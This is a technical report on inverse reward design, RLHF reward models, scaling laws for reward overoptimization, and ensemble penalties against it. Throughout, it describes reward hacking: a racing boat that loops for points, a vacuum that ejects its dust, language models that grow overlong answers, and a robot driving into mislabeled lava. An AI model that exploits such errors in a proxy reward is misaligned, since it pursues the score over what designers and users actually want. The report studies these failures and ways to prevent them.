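# Uncertainty-aware reward inference and its fate in the training of large language models

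## Reward models, their errors and the question asked here

Uncertainty-aware reward inference is a machine learning approach in which a system treats the goal it receives as evidence about what people want, and tracks how uncertain it remains about what they want. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed it between 2016 and 2020, mostly in small simulated worlds and on robots. In the same years, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were working on the method that later turned language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) into assistants such as ChatGPT. Both lines of work start from the problem that people find it hard to write down what they want.

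In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. The true reward is what the designer or user wants, and nobody has written it down in full. The system instead trains on a proxy reward, a written or learned score that stands in for the true reward. It can earn a high proxy reward by doing something the designer or user doesn't want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so that it can collect more, and a boat in a racing game that loops in place to gather points instead of winning the race.

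An engineer can at least try to write a reward formula for a boat race, but not for "write a tactful letter to my landlord", so researchers learn the proxy for such tasks from human judgements.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the network's scores served as the reward for training the policy. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

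Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method for language models in three steps. Developers first train a raw text predictor on example questions and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. They then have people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

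The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Under the formula, a large enough gap makes the choice almost certain, but people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10%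 chance that the person had answered at random.

The reinforcement learning step does not simply maximise the score. Its usual objective, for a prompt x and a response y, is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. Each response sampled from π has a probability under π and a probability under π_ref, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift is penalized, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

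This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

So the optimal policy is the reference policy with its responses reweighted by score. If one response scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.5. A response that the reference policy would never produce keeps probability zero whatever its score.

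Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without any reinforcement learning. The unchanged model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The reader of the winners nonetheless sees a different distribution of text from the model's own, and researchers commonly put the drift at

log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. A drift of 1.8 nats means that the returned response is typically about six times as probable under best-of-16 as under the plain model. Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is an upper bound and not, as many papers had assumed, the exact value. It is close when the model has so many ways of answering that it will hardly ever write the same response twice. It fails badly for something like a yes-or-no question with even odds, where the true drift can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats,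 while the formula grows without limit.

### Overoptimization

A reward model is trained on a finite number of comparisons, so it contains errors. Optimization favours whatever scores highest, including outputs that score highly because of those errors. Overoptimization begins when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits the gap between the two rewards.

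Practitioners had noticed this for years, but measuring it with people is expensive because each point on a curve needs many fresh judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the gold score at every stage.

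The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL drift, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas described the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a controls the early climb and b the later decline, and in most of the fits both changed smoothly as the proxy model grew. For best-of-n, the formula implies that the whole gain is lost once the drift reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues settled on this form using runs of up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, which is a fairer test than most fitted curves get.

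Several of their other findings matter for later work. Reward models improved with more data, but they scarcely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and four passes over the same data did no better than one. A language model five times larger gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so KL drift is a poor measure for comparing methods. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already reported a similar result with human judges. At equal reward, the two methods gave summaries of similar quality, but reinforcement learning had moved further from its starting model.

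Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done, but did not raise the gold reward attainable at any given drift from the initial policy. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to optimization pushing the policy toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that length is good, and optimization pushes the policy toward lengths at which this is no longer true. The researchers had seen models produce very long answers where a short one would have been better. If the proxy were simply the true reward plus random noise, selecting hard on it would partly favor answers with lucky noise, but under ordinary assumptions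 the true reward would still rise, only more slowly.

The gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies and may share their errors, and the design does not capture labellers who misjudge what they want. The design still became standard. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and found the same rise and fall.

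Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the newest version, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, to study how much drift a given amount of data can support. They argue that if the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses lies about σ × √(2 log m) above the average. Picking the best of n responses produces a drift of roughly log n nats, so K nats of drift raise quality by at most σ × √(2K), which explains the square-root climb at the start of the 2022 curves. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and no method can do better than find the best of those. The achievable gain therefore grows with the square root of either K or log M, whichever is smaller. Ten times as much data supports at most about 2.3 more nats of useful drift.

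Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward followed the predicted curve closely, and a straight line fitted poorly. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, so the diminishing returns are better established than their exact form. The study used no human judges, and it simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses instead of training a policy.

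The problem persists without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of the same inverted U.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's predictions can be uncertain for two different reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the human judgements the model learns from, which arises because people disagree. Coste and colleagues put agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. Asking a thousand more people whether a joke is funny would show more precisely how opinion divides, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement.

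The other reason is missing data. A reward model trained only on short and medium answers has no basis for scoring a very long one, and a few hundred comparisons of long answers would provide it. Uncertainty that more data would reduce is called epistemic.

An ordinary reward model does not distinguish label noise from a lack of data. When it gives two responses the same score, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an even split, whether thousands of judgements were divided or none were collected. The difference matters because a lack of data does more damage. When Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model, the gains still grew with data in much the same way. Noise of that sort averages out. In a region without any comparisons, the reward model stays wrong however consistent the labels are elsewhere, and optimization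 tends to move the policy into such regions.

### The Berkeley proposals and three tests

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at Berkeley that Stuart Russell founded in 2016. He led much of its research with Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, who both work on robot learning, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli, then students, did much of it along with others. Their work on rewards contains three ideas. First, a reward function, even one written by an engineer, is evidence of what its author wants, and a system should interpret it in light of the situations the author had in mind. Inverse reward design does this by calculating probabilities. Second, when the evidence leaves the author's wishes unclear, the system should act cautiously or ask. Third, demonstrations, corrections and answers to comparison questions can inform the same estimate as a written reward.

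Standard RLHF adopts few of the Berkeley ideas. It learns a reward from people but treats the resulting score as the goal, with a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves from the original model. Researchers have since added many methods that resemble these ideas. Because resemblance alone is weak evidence, this report applies three tests to each method.

One test is whether the mechanism is the same. The KL penalty makes a policy conservative, as the Berkeley group wanted, but it uses no estimate of uncertainty and penalizes every departure from the reference policy, including those the reward model rates highly on good evidence. Penalizing responses on which several reward models disagree comes closer, because the caution then depends on uncertainty.

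Citations, shared researchers and stated motives are better evidence than resemblance that one method descends from another, but they can be mixed. In their 2017 paper on human preferences, Christiano and colleagues remark that their method could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a Berkeley framework in which a person and a robot both work to maximise the person's reward. They also say that their algorithm follows the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues, who had published on learning from preferences in 2012 and 2014. The first remark shows that they knew the Berkeley work, but the second is better evidence of where the algorithm came from. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, found that writing on RLHF seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of working out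 a reward from behaviour, on which much of the Berkeley work builds. They attribute this to the engineering route by which a stable form of RLHF emerged.

The last test is whether developers apply the method when training the models that people use. A technical report that names the method shows this for one model. A missing mention is weak evidence that the method wasn't used because, as Lambert notes, the developers of the most complex recent models have not published their training in full. RLHF is a smaller share of that training than it was in 2022. By 2026, developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and some finish by merging several specialist models into one. A method for handling uncertain human preferences has no obvious use in those other stages, so even if every developer adopted one, it might shape only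 part of what a released model does.

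## Inferring the intended reward from the written one

Inverse reward design (IRD) is the most explicit version of the Berkeley idea that a written reward is evidence of its author's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain it with an engineer, Alice, who wants a mobile robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that has this effect, tests the robot on terrain with only dirt and grass, and deploys it. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises the reward as written may drive into it.

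Alice's test terrain had no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the reward she wrote. Her choice of reward is therefore no evidence about whether she minds lava, and the robot should stay uncertain about that. The terrain did include grass, so her choice is evidence about how she values grass.

### From a written reward to a posterior

IRD describes a path by its feature counts, which are the number of steps, grass cells and lava cells on it and whether it ends at the target. A reward function is a list of weights, one per feature, and a path's reward is the sum of its counts multiplied by their weights. Alice's true weights are w*, and the proxy weights she writes down are w̃. The training environment M̃ is the world she has in mind while writing them, made up of a map, the available moves and where they lead.

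To work back from w̃ to w*, the robot needs a model of how Alice arrives at a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ e^(β × w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the paths a robot would take on the training map with w̃ as its reward, so w*·φ̃ is the true reward those paths would earn. β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards and is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she almost always picks one that produces the best available behaviour.

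Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w for the true weights in light of the proxy:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the candidate's probability before any evidence. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of e^(β × w·φ) over every proxy Alice could have written, where φ stands for the feature counts that proxy would have produced.

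Z(w) can separate candidate rewards that the term e^(β × w·φ̃) scores equally. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. On the training map the robot can reach the target in three steps, two of them on grass, or in five steps on dirt, and Alice's proxy makes it take the dirt route. One candidate for the true reward subtracts 2 for each grass cell, so the grass route scores 3 and the dirt route 5. Another has no grass penalty, so the routes score 7 and 5. Both candidates give 5 to the route the robot took, so e^(β × w·φ̃) is the same for both, but Z(w) differs. If Alice could have written one proxy for each route, and β = 1, a designer who dislikes grass would have written the dirt proxy with probability e^5 / (e^5 + e^3), or 88%. A designer indifferent to grass would have written it with probability e^5 / (e^5 + e^7), or 12%. From an even prior, the candidate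 that penalises grass is therefore about seven times as probable.

Either candidate could also include a weight for lava. The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever proxy Alice writes, and the weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). If lava weights of 0, −10 and +10 were equally likely beforehand, they are equally likely afterwards. The robot therefore stays uncertain where Alice's tests were uninformative, and its beliefs about lava come entirely from the prior. If that prior were concentrated near zero, the robot would be as reckless as if it had taken Alice's reward literally.

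Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. IRD applies the same reasoning to rewards, comparing the one the author wrote with others she could have written.

A written proxy reward can be useful even if no robot will maximise it directly. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argues that a robot which infers goals from people's actions can only interpret actions that would be best under some reward. People often can't produce such actions; nobody can steer a seven-jointed arm motor by motor, for example. A written reward, however, always has some best course of action.

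The model also requires a training environment, which could be either a real test setting or a picture in the designer's head. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a company that fits out a warehouse as a range of living rooms and has engineers adjust a household robot's reward until it behaves well there. The company then knows the training environment exactly, whereas a picture in the designer's head is much harder to write down. Hadfield-Menell added that designers choose test environments partly to convey what matters to them, and that the model does not use this information.

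### Two ways to approximate the constant

Finding the feature counts for a single proxy means solving a planning problem on the training map, and computing Z(w) requires doing this for every possible proxy. Exact calculation is infeasible when the set of proxies is large or infinite.

One shortcut is to sample a limited number of proxies, plan once for each, and reuse the results for every candidate:

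Z(w) ≈ e^(β × w·φ_w) + Σ e^(β × w·φ_i)

The φ_i are the feature counts for the sampled proxies. The first term uses φ_w, the counts for a robot that optimises the candidate w itself, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included it because they found that it helped. The dissertation suggests that it helps because the largest term is a reasonable approximation to a sum of exponentials, and no attainable behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour that optimises w. Without this term, if the sample contained nothing that w rates highly, Z(w) would be too small and w would look too probable. Including it requires solving one extra planning problem for every candidate.

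The other shortcut replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all paths on the training map:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ e^(w·φ(ξ)))^β, summing over paths ξ

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave on the training map under Alice's proxy, treats the result as β imaginary demonstrations by Alice, and infers her reward from them. A larger β means Alice is assumed to be a better designer. The substitution is reasonable because the model assumes that a proxy only indicates which behaviour is good on the training map.

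### Choosing a path under uncertainty

The posterior does not determine what the robot should do. Suppose that on a new map it can reach the target in three steps, one of them through lava, or in six steps on dirt. If reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1, the dirt path has a total reward of 4 and the lava path has 7 plus the lava weight.

| Lava weight | Short path through lava | Detour |
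|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 |
| −10 | −3 | 4 |
| +10 | 17 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 4 |
| Worst case | −3 | 4 |

A planner that maximizes average reward takes the lava path, which averages 7 against the detour's 4. Since the reward is a weighted sum, a path's average reward over the posterior equals its reward under the average weights, so this calculation ignores the posterior's spread. A planner that maximizes worst-case reward takes the detour, which scores 4 at worst against −3 for the lava path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned for the worst case. They drew a set of weight vectors from the posterior and looked for the path whose lowest reward across the set was highest.

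Standard decision theory recommends planning for the average reward, and Filan pressed Hadfield-Menell on this. Hadfield-Menell answered that if the prior makes good surprises as likely as bad ones, the unknown terrain could just as well be a magic carpet that carries the robot to the gold. Designers may have reason to expect catastrophes, and risk aversion lets them account for that without specifying exactly how likely each one is. Filan pointed out that making extreme values more likely would not be enough, because the bad extremes have to outweigh the good ones. In the example, if the +10 becomes another 0, so that lava may be harmful or harmless but never good, the average value of the lava path falls to 3.7 and even a planner that uses the average takes the detour.

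So worst-case planning is a fairly crude substitute for a better prior, because it ignores how probable the worst case is. A lava weight with a 1% probability appears in about a tenth of sets of ten samples and in nearly two-thirds of sets of a hundred, so the robot's caution depends partly on how many samples the programmer draws.

The paper's appendix also compares two ways of taking the minimum. The planner can find the worst reward function for the whole path or for each step separately. The step-by-step version is more cautious because it can combine one function's low reward for lava with another's low reward for grass. It was also substantially more robust, and this choice made the biggest difference of any the researchers tried. They suspect this is because the inference is approximate. The whole-path version works only if a single sample contains the worst case for every terrain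 type, while the step-by-step version works if each terrain type's worst case appears in some sample.

### Why the worst case needs a reference level

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that he took a long time to find out why. Only differences in reward matter, as with a reward model's scores, so the inference can't determine the constant in a reward function, and each sampled function ends up with an arbitrary one. This doesn't affect a planner that maximizes average reward, because the constants shift every path's average by the same amount. But a worst-case planner may take its lowest value from the function with the lowest constant, whether or not the path crosses lava.

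In the table, the detour happened to be worth 4 under all three reward functions. Suppose that the function with lava at −10 also adds 20 to every path, and the one with lava at +10 subtracts 15. Neither change affects which path scores higher under either function. But the lava path is now worth 7, 17 or 2, and the detour 4, 24 or −11. The worst cases are 2 and −11, so the planner, which is meant to be cautious, chooses the lava path.

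The remedy is to choose a reference point on which all the reward functions must agree and measure every path from it. The choice of reference point can change which path the planner takes. If the detour counts as zero, the lava path is worth 3, −7 or 13, and the planner takes the detour. If the lava path counts as zero, the detour is worth −3, 7 or −13, and the planner takes the lava path. According to the appendix, when there are only two options, the planner picks the one set to zero unless the other beats it under every sampled reward function.

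The reference level is therefore the robot's fallback behaviour, and someone has to choose it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan, "you have to say what to do in that case." Filan had worried that a machine that interprets its instructions would be harder to predict than one that follows them literally. Hadfield-Menell saw the choice of fallback as where designers build in the predictable part of a robot's behaviour.

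Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference levels:

- **The starting position.** If staying put is worth zero under every reward function, the robot tends to stay where it is when the estimates vary widely.
- **The average feature counts from the training map.** The robot then falls back on paths that resemble those it would have taken there.
- **The other paths available.** The planner subtracts log Σ e^(w·φ(ξ)), taken over all paths, from each path's reward. The result is the log probability of the path under that reward function, so the planner favours paths that compare well with the alternatives whichever function is right.

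The training counts did best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which let the robot usually find a path much like the ones from training. They expected the right fallback to vary with the situation. RLHF makes a similar choice of fallback when it measures drift from the reference policy.

### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland, the testbed in the 2017 paper, is a grid on which the robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and worst-case planning, one for each approximation of Z(w), and measured the share of runs in which each robot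 touched lava.

The simplest version tests for side effects. The robot has a sensor reading for each terrain type, including lava, and the proxy weights are random. No training map contains lava, so the lava weight has no effect on behaviour in training. The literal robot acts on whatever lava weight the proxy happens to have, while the IRD robot avoids the lava.

A second version models reward hacking. The robot has two sensors that each report dirt, grass or target, and they always agree on the training maps. On the test maps, one sensor reports lava as target and the other reports it as grass. The boat race is similar, in that the designer expected points and winning to go together, but in the actual game they did not. If the literal robot's proxy relies on the sensor that reports lava as target, the robot heads for the lava whenever it is closer than the real target. Under IRD, a reward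 that relies on the other sensor is just as probable as the proxy, so the worst-case planner goes to the target that both sensors recognise. The IRD robots did better than the literal one here as well, with no change to the method.

Both versions make the task easier by giving the robot a lava sensor, which it wouldn't have for something truly unforeseen. In the harder experiments, the robot instead sees only 50 numbers from each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. Alice wants rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava exists. In one variant, she takes 1,000 examples of the safe terrain types and fits a linear formula that predicts those rewards from the 50 numbers. IRD did about as well as it had with the sensors. Many linear formulas fit the three familiar types but disagree about lava. Some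 give it a very low value, and the worst-case planner plans according to those.

In the other variant, Alice first trains a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then attaches her rewards to the labels. Every method did much worse. The classifier has no label for lava, so on a map with several lava cells there is a fair chance that it labels at least one of them a target, and the literal robot then heads for that cell. IRD does worse for a different reason: the training behaviour it learns from now depends on the labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. IRD has to find a linear reward that reproduces this behaviour before it can work out how uncertain that reward is, and finding one is much easier when the proxy is itself linear in the raw numbers. The result is a problem for IRD because designers of real systems commonly attach rewards to the output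 of a trained classifier.

These experiments show that the mechanism works as designed in a small world, but they leave much untested. Counting lava contact does not measure whether the robot finishes its task, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planner by comparing options on the same side-effect and reward-hacking setups they later reported. The experiments did not include any proxy rewards written by people.

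### Limits and later versions

*Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges the main weakness of worst-case planning: the robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones. It would steer around lava, but also around an unexpected pot of gold. The paper suggests using the posterior to ask the designer questions, and Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, developed a way to choose the most informative ones.

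IRD can also only find a reward that is among its candidates. These are all weighted sums of features, and "Inverse Reward Design" notes that if Lavaland described terrain by red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum would capture what Alice wants. Inferring the weights can't make up for a missing feature. Hadfield-Menell made this broader point to Filan with the example of Facebook, which can measure how much people use the site but has no measure of how much they regret it. IRD's model of the designer is also simple. It treats Alice's errors as random, so it does not cover an Alice who makes the same mistake every time, for instance by always underrating how bad a slow route is.

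Computation is the other obstacle, because inference requires solving planning problems exactly and repeatedly. This is feasible on a small grid but quickly becomes infeasible beyond that. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the Bayesian inference then available could not track uncertainty as powerful systems would need, and he called for heavy investment in estimating uncertainty about rewards.

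*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a follow-up to IRD, made the method more practical by letting the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. It treats the proxies as independent evidence about the same true reward. Hadfield-Menell reports studies with human subjects in which inference from a series of proxies reduced the overall design effort and improved the robot's performance in environments the designers had not seen. These studies are better evidence than Lavaland that people can write proxies a robot can learn from in this way.

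*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) is the most direct attempt to get past the pot-of-gold problem. It combines worst-case planning with questions to the designer. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches. For each batch, it chooses a handful of possible reward functions and asks the designer which one works best in each environment. The robot updates its posterior after every answer and carries it into the next batch. In the meantime, it plans cautiously, either for the worst case among 10 or 100 sampled reward functions or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward.

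In the lava example, the short path's values of 7, −3 and 17 have a mean of 7 and a variance of about 67, while the detour has a variance of zero. A planner that subtracts a multiple of the variance takes the detour once that multiple exceeds about 0.045. Unlike planning for the worst case, this penalty can be as mild or severe as the designer likes, but it penalises a chance of +10 exactly as much as an equal chance of −10.

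Liampas tested the system on 12-by-12 grids. Active IRD, which questions the designer about a single environment, came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. The batch version identified it after 10 to 30 updates, each based on one answer about one environment, and larger batches needed fewer updates. Using varied environments helps because a reward function that produces good behaviour in one may produce bad behaviour in another. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the system needed about 40 updates. Early on, while the robot was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's paths had almost half the variance of paths from a planner that maximised the average reward.

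While the posterior was wide, the cautious robot still tended to stay near its starting point and earned much less than the average planner, a failing that Liampas calls "blindness to success". The gap shrank abruptly at about the time the average planner became optimal, when little reason for caution remained. A variance penalty with a coefficient of 1 gave the best balance, and Liampas left more refined planners to future work.

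The other limits of the 2017 paper mostly remained. The rewards were still weighted sums. The robot had a slot for each new feature from the beginning, which the earlier environments set to zero, so these features were not new in the way that lava was. Bayesian inference still took the most computation, and limited computing power ruled out the better ways of choosing questions. The designer was a program that knew the true reward and answered with some random error, as in the 2018 work. A person would have to judge a list of weights by imagining what a robot would do with them, separately for every environment in a batch. When Liampas tried accepting a single answer for the whole batch, the posterior never settled on one reward function.

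## Penalising responses on which reward models disagree

The IRD robot can be cautious because it plans with many possible reward functions at once. Standard RLHF produces a single reward model, but a developer can train more, and they will differ. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons with the same settings, varying only the random element in training. The ten models gave widely different scores to one ordinary answer about who created Superman.

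Researchers call such a set an ensemble and treat its disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Separately trained models should agree when the comparisons show which response is better, but each generalises differently when no comparison is relevant. Penalising disagreement should therefore steer the policy away from responses whose scores are not supported by the comparisons.

### Turning several scores into one

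Reinforcement learning needs one number per response. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for getting it from the scores R_1 to R_k that k reward models give:

mean: R = (R_1 + … + R_k) / k

worst case: R = the lowest of R_1, …, R_k

uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreement. The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

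| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.5, 3.4, 3.6, 3.5, −1.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 0.98 |
| C | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 6.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.28 |

The fifth model's low score for B is either a mistake or the only sign that something is wrong with the response. Under the mean, the other four scores outweigh it and B beats A, but B loses under the other two rules.

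C has the opposite pattern, in which one faulty model overrates a response. Optimization tends to find such responses because the high score raises their average, and C has the highest mean. The worst-case rule is unaffected by the 6.5 and puts C just above A, which seems reasonable. The variance penalty treats a lone high score like a lone low one, so C scores 1.28, below all five models' scores for it.

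The result also depends on λ, since B still beats A when λ is below about 0.19. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n sampling but 0.1 in some reinforcement learning runs, and B would win at 0.1.

The worst-case rule has the same form as the planner that did best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a path ξ the value

Σ min_w w·φ(s), summing over the steps s of ξ

where w ranges over reward functions sampled from the posterior. Putting a response in place of a step, and reward models in place of the sampled functions, gives the worst-case rule. The match includes the extra caution of working step by step. Over a batch of prompts, the lowest score can come from a different reward model for each response. A less cautious developer could look for the single reward model under which the policy does worst overall, which would correspond to the whole-path version.

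IRD samples its candidates from a posterior, so they cover every lava weight that the prior allows and Alice's choice does not rule out. An ensemble's members differ only because of chance in training, so their spread need not match the range of rewards that fit the data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors.

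Ensembles also have the problem that made Hadfield-Menell's first cautious planner fail, because each reward model's zero is arbitrary. Suppose the fifth model adds 5 to every score. It still ranks responses the same way, but it now gives A 7.0 and B 4.0. The lowest scores become 1.9 for A and 3.4 for B, so the worst-case rule switches to B. The variance penalty also switches to B, because the models now appear to disagree about A. Only the ranking by mean score is unaffected, since the shift raises both averages by one point. A developer using either cautious rule therefore has to put the models on a common scale first.

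*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) includes this step in a worst-case rule. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's implied reward is the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference policy. The method trains several such models on different parts of the data. For each model, it takes the response's implied reward and subtracts the model's average implied reward over responses to the same prompt outside that model's training data. It then takes the minimum across the models. The reference level is thus the average response in the dataset, much like the training feature counts that worked best in Lavaland.

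### How much ensembles helped

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in the gold-model setup. The policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family of open language models, wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. The researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five reward models on each version, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

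The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a drift of about 8.4 nats. All three rules raised the final gold score over the average result from optimizing the five reward models one at a time, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization in either condition, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

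With clean labels, averaging the five models' rewards also produced a gain of about 30%, presumably because their individual errors partly cancel. Averaging is not a cautious rule, so some of this gain does not come from caution. The case for penalising disagreement rests on the results with noisy labels and with reinforcement learning.

Label noise is aleatoric, but it made a method aimed at epistemic uncertainty more useful. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the five models disagreed much more from the outset, probably because each learned somewhat different spurious patterns from the wrong labels in a limited set of comparisons. More data would remove that disagreement, so it counts as epistemic.

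For reinforcement learning, the researchers ran 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy gradually. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01, they stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it took a weight of 0.2 and reduced performance considerably. In the formula for the optimal policy, where β is the KL weight, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 150 when β = 0.2 and by e^100 when β = 0.01. A weight of 0.01 therefore hardly restrains the policy in the long run, though it evidently made a difference over 3,000 steps.

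For their main comparison, the researchers gave each rule whichever KL weight produced the best final gold score. A developer without a gold model can't tune this way. The more useful result may be that, with noisy labels, the cautious rules matched or beat a single reward model at every KL weight tried, and beat it by a wide margin at small ones. A badly chosen weight therefore does less harm under the cautious rules.

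The experiment also measured how much the five models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.1. This is consistent with the view that overoptimization occurs as the policy drifts toward responses for which the reward models have little relevant training data. However, it is weak evidence that the penalty keeps the policy away from errors, because the rule penalises this variance directly.

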